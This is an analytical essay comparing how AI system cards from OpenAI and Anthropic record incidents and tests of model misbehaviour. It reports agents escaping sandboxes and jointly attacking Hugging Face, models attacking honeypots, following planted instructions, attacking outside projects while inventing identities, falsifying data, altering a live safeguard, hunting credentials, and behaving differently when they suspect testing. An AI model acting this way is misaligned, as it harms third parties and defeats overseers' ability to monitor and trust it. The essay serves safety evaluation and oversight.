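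By contrast, OpenAI in 2024 described o1-preview's use of an open management service among the results of its hacking tests. The incident didn't change the model's rating, but anyone checking the rating would find the incident next to it.

### The Hugging Face attack in the Astra card

The attack on Hugging Face has no obvious place in any system card. OpenAI publishes cards for models that it releases, so the prototype that carried out most of the attack doesn't have one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and describes a model that OpenAI says was not involved. The card still mentions the attack several times, in the chapters on internal use and on alignment.

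In the chapter on internal use, OpenAI writes that the attack led it to put strict controls on training and testing, and that it strengthened these controls after deciding that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Astra models must now pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff can use them, then go through a period of restricted use before becoming widely available as coding agents inside the company. A monitoring system can page staff, who can stop a model's work.

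An incident can lead to serious safeguards without counting toward a capability rating. OpenAI chose to adopt some controls in direct response to the attack, and it could presumably relax these more easily than the safeguards its Preparedness Framework requires. OpenAI writes that the framework requires safeguards for internal use because of Astra's hacking skill and its ability to act autonomously.

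The card's explanation of Astra's Critical rating relies on automated tests, assessments by OpenAI's experts and outside testing by Irregular, and doesn't cite the attack. Leaving it out is reasonable because Astra took no part in the attack, but it means no rating in the card is based on the best evidence that OpenAI's models can break into a real company.

The attack seems to have influenced how OpenAI tests for dangerous capability. OpenAI now runs a fully offline version of ExploitGym, partly to give models fewer ways to escape. It also built Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges to break through software resembling what OpenAI uses internally to run code, read files and control outgoing connections. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI points out that its security also relies on further barriers around this software.

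Sandbox Bench is the card's closest thing to a planned test of the ability the July agents showed when they left their sandboxes. Sol's low score fits its small part in the attack. An outsider could learn more about sandbox escape from these 22 challenges than from any of the card's alignment results.

The expert assessments behind the Critical rating also covered some teamwork. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents, and the experts weren't allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. It took 29 hours to break out of a version of the browser that lacked some of the public release's protections, then another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release. It gained control of the operating system within 12 hours. The helpers worked on an assigned goal, whereas the July agents found each other and organised themselves. The card includes no test of what hundreds of independent agents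 could achieve together.

### A test built from the attack

After the July attack, OpenAI built its main new alignment test, the hard version of ExploitGym in which Sol often attacked the surrounding infrastructure and Astra never did. OpenAI planted a second flag there as a honeypot, or bait, and says that getting it takes about as much effort as solving one of ExploitGym's easier problems.

OpenAI ran a slightly updated version for an appendix it added on 22 September. This version separates attempts from successes for two older models.

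| Model | Runs with an attempt on the honeypot | Runs in which it succeeded | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 53.0% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model | 19.7% | 9.9% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% | Cannot be calculated |

Luna was less willing and less able than Sol to attack the honeypot. The test doesn't show whether the GPT-6 models could have attacked it, because they never tried. But in a separate monitoring study, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the same kind of target, and some of its attacks succeeded. Astra's zero on the honeypot test therefore at least partly reflects unwillingness to attack.

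OpenAI says it did not train Astra on honeypots of this kind, which makes the result of zero more impressive. It had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and Astra seems to have generalised from that training to a new situation. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised the alignment chapter to explain this and to stress the limits of the result. The test has only two planted services, and a model that leaves both alone might still cross some other boundary.

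OpenAI also built tests of unwanted communication between agents. In 43% of a sample of its runs on the honeypot test, Sol speculated about whether other agents were present and whether it could contact them. Astra did so in under 4% of its runs, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of cases. In another test, the models found a simulated message board with instructions to, for example, disclose private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions.

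These are useful measures of willingness to cooperate with strangers. But OpenAI acknowledges that none of them covers agents working for the same user in its coding product, though it had seen such agents communicating in internal testing.

### UK AISI's result for the same model

UK AISI tested Astra on a different kind of incident, in which models had attacked real open-source projects. The tests simulated difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models generated every response from the simulated world, so Astra couldn't reach any real system.

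OpenAI reports in the card that Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise's scope in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the rules did not mention internet access. It wrote malicious code for projects it had no permission to attack and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Even at that rate, 100 similar exercises would have a 33% chance of at least one violation.

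In a subset of runs that were more likely to bring out such behaviour, Astra considered the scope in its written reasoning every time, so it had not simply overlooked the rules. It often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. If it attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it treats real targets. But models from other developers had mistaken real systems for fake ones, and Astra might do the same.

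The same model never attacked the honeypots in OpenAI's test but went out of bounds in 12% of runs in UK AISI's. The two tests gave it different opportunities to misbehave, and an agent that leaves the test's own infrastructure alone may still attack third parties on the internet. A developer that tests only for a repeat of its own incident could easily miss a different kind. Astra's card is more informative because it includes a test based on incidents at other organisations.

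UK AISI's result couldn't have directly supported the cybersecurity rating, because a language model simulating a computer doesn't show whether an attack would work on a real one. The result is evidence about what Astra would attempt, so it belongs in the alignment chapter.

### Anthropic's cards from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers reward hacking in a separate chapter from the alignment assessment and the capability tests. That chapter includes countermeasures, test results and advice on writing prompts. The alignment chapter includes tests of whether Opus 4 would try to copy itself out of Anthropic's systems. The capability tests for autonomy mostly measure software engineering and AI research.

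Because reward hacking was covered in a separate chapter, it had no obvious way to lead to stronger safeguards. One team tested specific capabilities and wrote a report, a second team criticised it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then decided the level of protection. Anthropic says the evidence consisted of automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people, and assessments by outside experts. It also counted the scores of every version tested during training, because an early version may reveal an ability that the released one doesn't show. By the same reasoning, an unplanned success by any version should count.

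Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, also from 2025, assessed whether its models might deliberately undermine the company in ways that could contribute to a later catastrophe. It excluded hard-coded test answers, which was sensible because hard-coding is usually just a way to pass the test. But OpenAI later found that rewarding small cheats in training can make an agent more likely to cheat elsewhere, so hard-coding may be an early sign of something more serious.

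By April 2026, Anthropic was examining some abilities as part of its alignment work. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on abilities that would help a misaligned model, such as keeping secrets, reasoning in ways people can't read, and acting carefully and decisively. These affect how much harm a model could do before anyone noticed. They differ from the skill of breaking out of a sandbox, which Mythos Preview had shown when a tester told it to escape.

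Incidents later led Anthropic to raise one of its published risk ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, rated their alignment risk "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated that rating on 24 July. Within a week, UK AISI had stopped the exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders, and Anthropic had disclosed its own incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gave a rating of "low", one step higher. Anthropic cited its August risk report and the disclosures about its hacking tests.

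This was a rating of the danger from the models' own behaviour, not of their hacking ability. The change was small, and readers can't tell from words such as "low" how much more likely Anthropic thought serious harm had become. But the change shows that a developer can count incidents filed under alignment against a model when it rates alignment risk.

The November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews chapter by chapter, keeps the same division between behaviour and ability. Alignment risk is now part of the chapter on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but hacking skill has a separate chapter. The alignment chapter covers sandbox escapes and a test of whether the model would publish harmful software packages, as Mythos 5 did in one of Anthropic's incidents.

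Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, tentatively agreed that the alignment risk was still low. He described Anthropic's marginal decisions under its policy as "a function of vibes", meaning that the company collects a lot of data and then makes a judgement. He said most of these decisions are good.

Anthropic responds to hacking skill with safeguards even without a formal threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Those protections are aimed at people who might use the model to attack someone. They would not have prevented Anthropic's own incidents, because the testers had switched off the usual filters. In such tests the main protections are a secure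 sandbox, close monitoring and a model that behaves well, which is a good reason to treat the incidents as an alignment problem too.

The cards can be compared by what each chapter was able to change.

| Document | Where the behaviour appears | What it could change there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview card, 2024 | Hacking tests | The capability rating, which stayed Low |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 card, 2025 | A separate chapter on reward hacking | Training and advice on prompts |
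| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 | Internal use and alignment | Controls on internal use, monitoring and new alignment tests |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card, September 2026 | Alignment risk | The alignment risk rating, which rose to "low" |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 card, November 2026 | Alignment | The alignment risk rating, which stayed "low" |

### What a repeatable test gains and loses

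Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and tested Mythos 5.2 in it. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). An incident could not have provided this comparison, because it happens once, to one model, under conditions nobody chose. A planned test can give every model the same opportunity many times and show whether new training has worked, without putting outsiders at risk.

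But the test measures how often a model escapes when escape is easy. It doesn't show whether the model could break out of a properly secured sandbox. In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) accurately describes the result as a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests. A reader who saw only the words "fewer sandbox escapes" might still conclude that the model had become less able to escape.

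Mythos 5.2's ability to find flaws had improved. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that it had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for new flaws. In a test with 1,829 published flaws, Pogorelec reports, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Finding flaws is an important part of the skill needed to escape, though a model must also be able to use them.

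A rate also treats every violation alike. Suppose testers run two models 1,000 times each in a weakened sandbox. The first model picks up a stray password in 200 runs. The second does so in 19 runs, and in one more run it exploits a previously unknown flaw to get through a barrier that had been properly secured. The first model's rate is 20% and the second's is 2%, but the second has shown the more dangerous ability. Testers would need to record the hardest step in each run to notice this.

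In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra had about half as many serious violations as Sol. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, and in one case it changed a safeguard on a live system to get its work through. Credentials helped the July agents get into Hugging Face, so credential searches deserve more attention than the lower total suggests.

Another weakness is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. In 9.6% of tasks in the same coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol, so awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. But this check would miss any awareness that the models didn't write down.

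Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was more cautious. In one of its simulated tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about its alignment in either direction. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

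A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave badly. On the honeypot test, OpenAI found that Sol sometimes reasoned about whether the target was a trap, yet it attacked in more than half of its runs overall. A model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing around it is real, as some of Anthropic's models did. Suspicion can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of bad behavior, and testers can't correct for it without knowing which it did.

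An unplanned incident has the advantage that nobody staged it. The July agents knew they were in a test, but they attacked real systems that nobody had prepared for them. A developer can use a planned version to test whether a later model would take a similar opportunity, but the original incident remains better evidence of how far the earlier models could get.

### What outside readers still cannot learn

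OpenAI grades misaligned behaviour in its coding simulation on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The company writes that its monitor has assigned level 4 only by mistake or in artificial tests. OpenAI mentions the Hugging Face attack as a case of more severe misbehaviour but doesn't say which level it would have received. If it would have received level 3, a joint attack by hundreds of agents would be in the same class as deleting a single user's files.

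Readers also can't see how the Safety Advisory Group weighed the attack. OpenAI publishes a summary of the safeguards report that the group used for Astra and withholds details that could help attackers. Some secrecy is necessary, because flaws may remain unpatched and a full account would make the safeguards easier to defeat. But OpenAI could say whether the group considered the attack as evidence about other models' capability, and why it did or did not change a rating, without revealing how the attack worked.

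The outside tests fill only part of this gap. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. UK AISI also had limited time and could not finish testing how well monitors would catch Astra while it worked as an agent. Both tested a new model, so neither could establish how capable the July prototype had been.

A developer could make its system cards much more useful by listing each serious incident in the capability chapter as well as the alignment chapter. Each entry would need to give the barrier, the hardest step, the model version and any effect on the rating. For a model that was never released, the developer could publish the same entry in a separate risk report, so that the most capable model in an incident is not the least documented.
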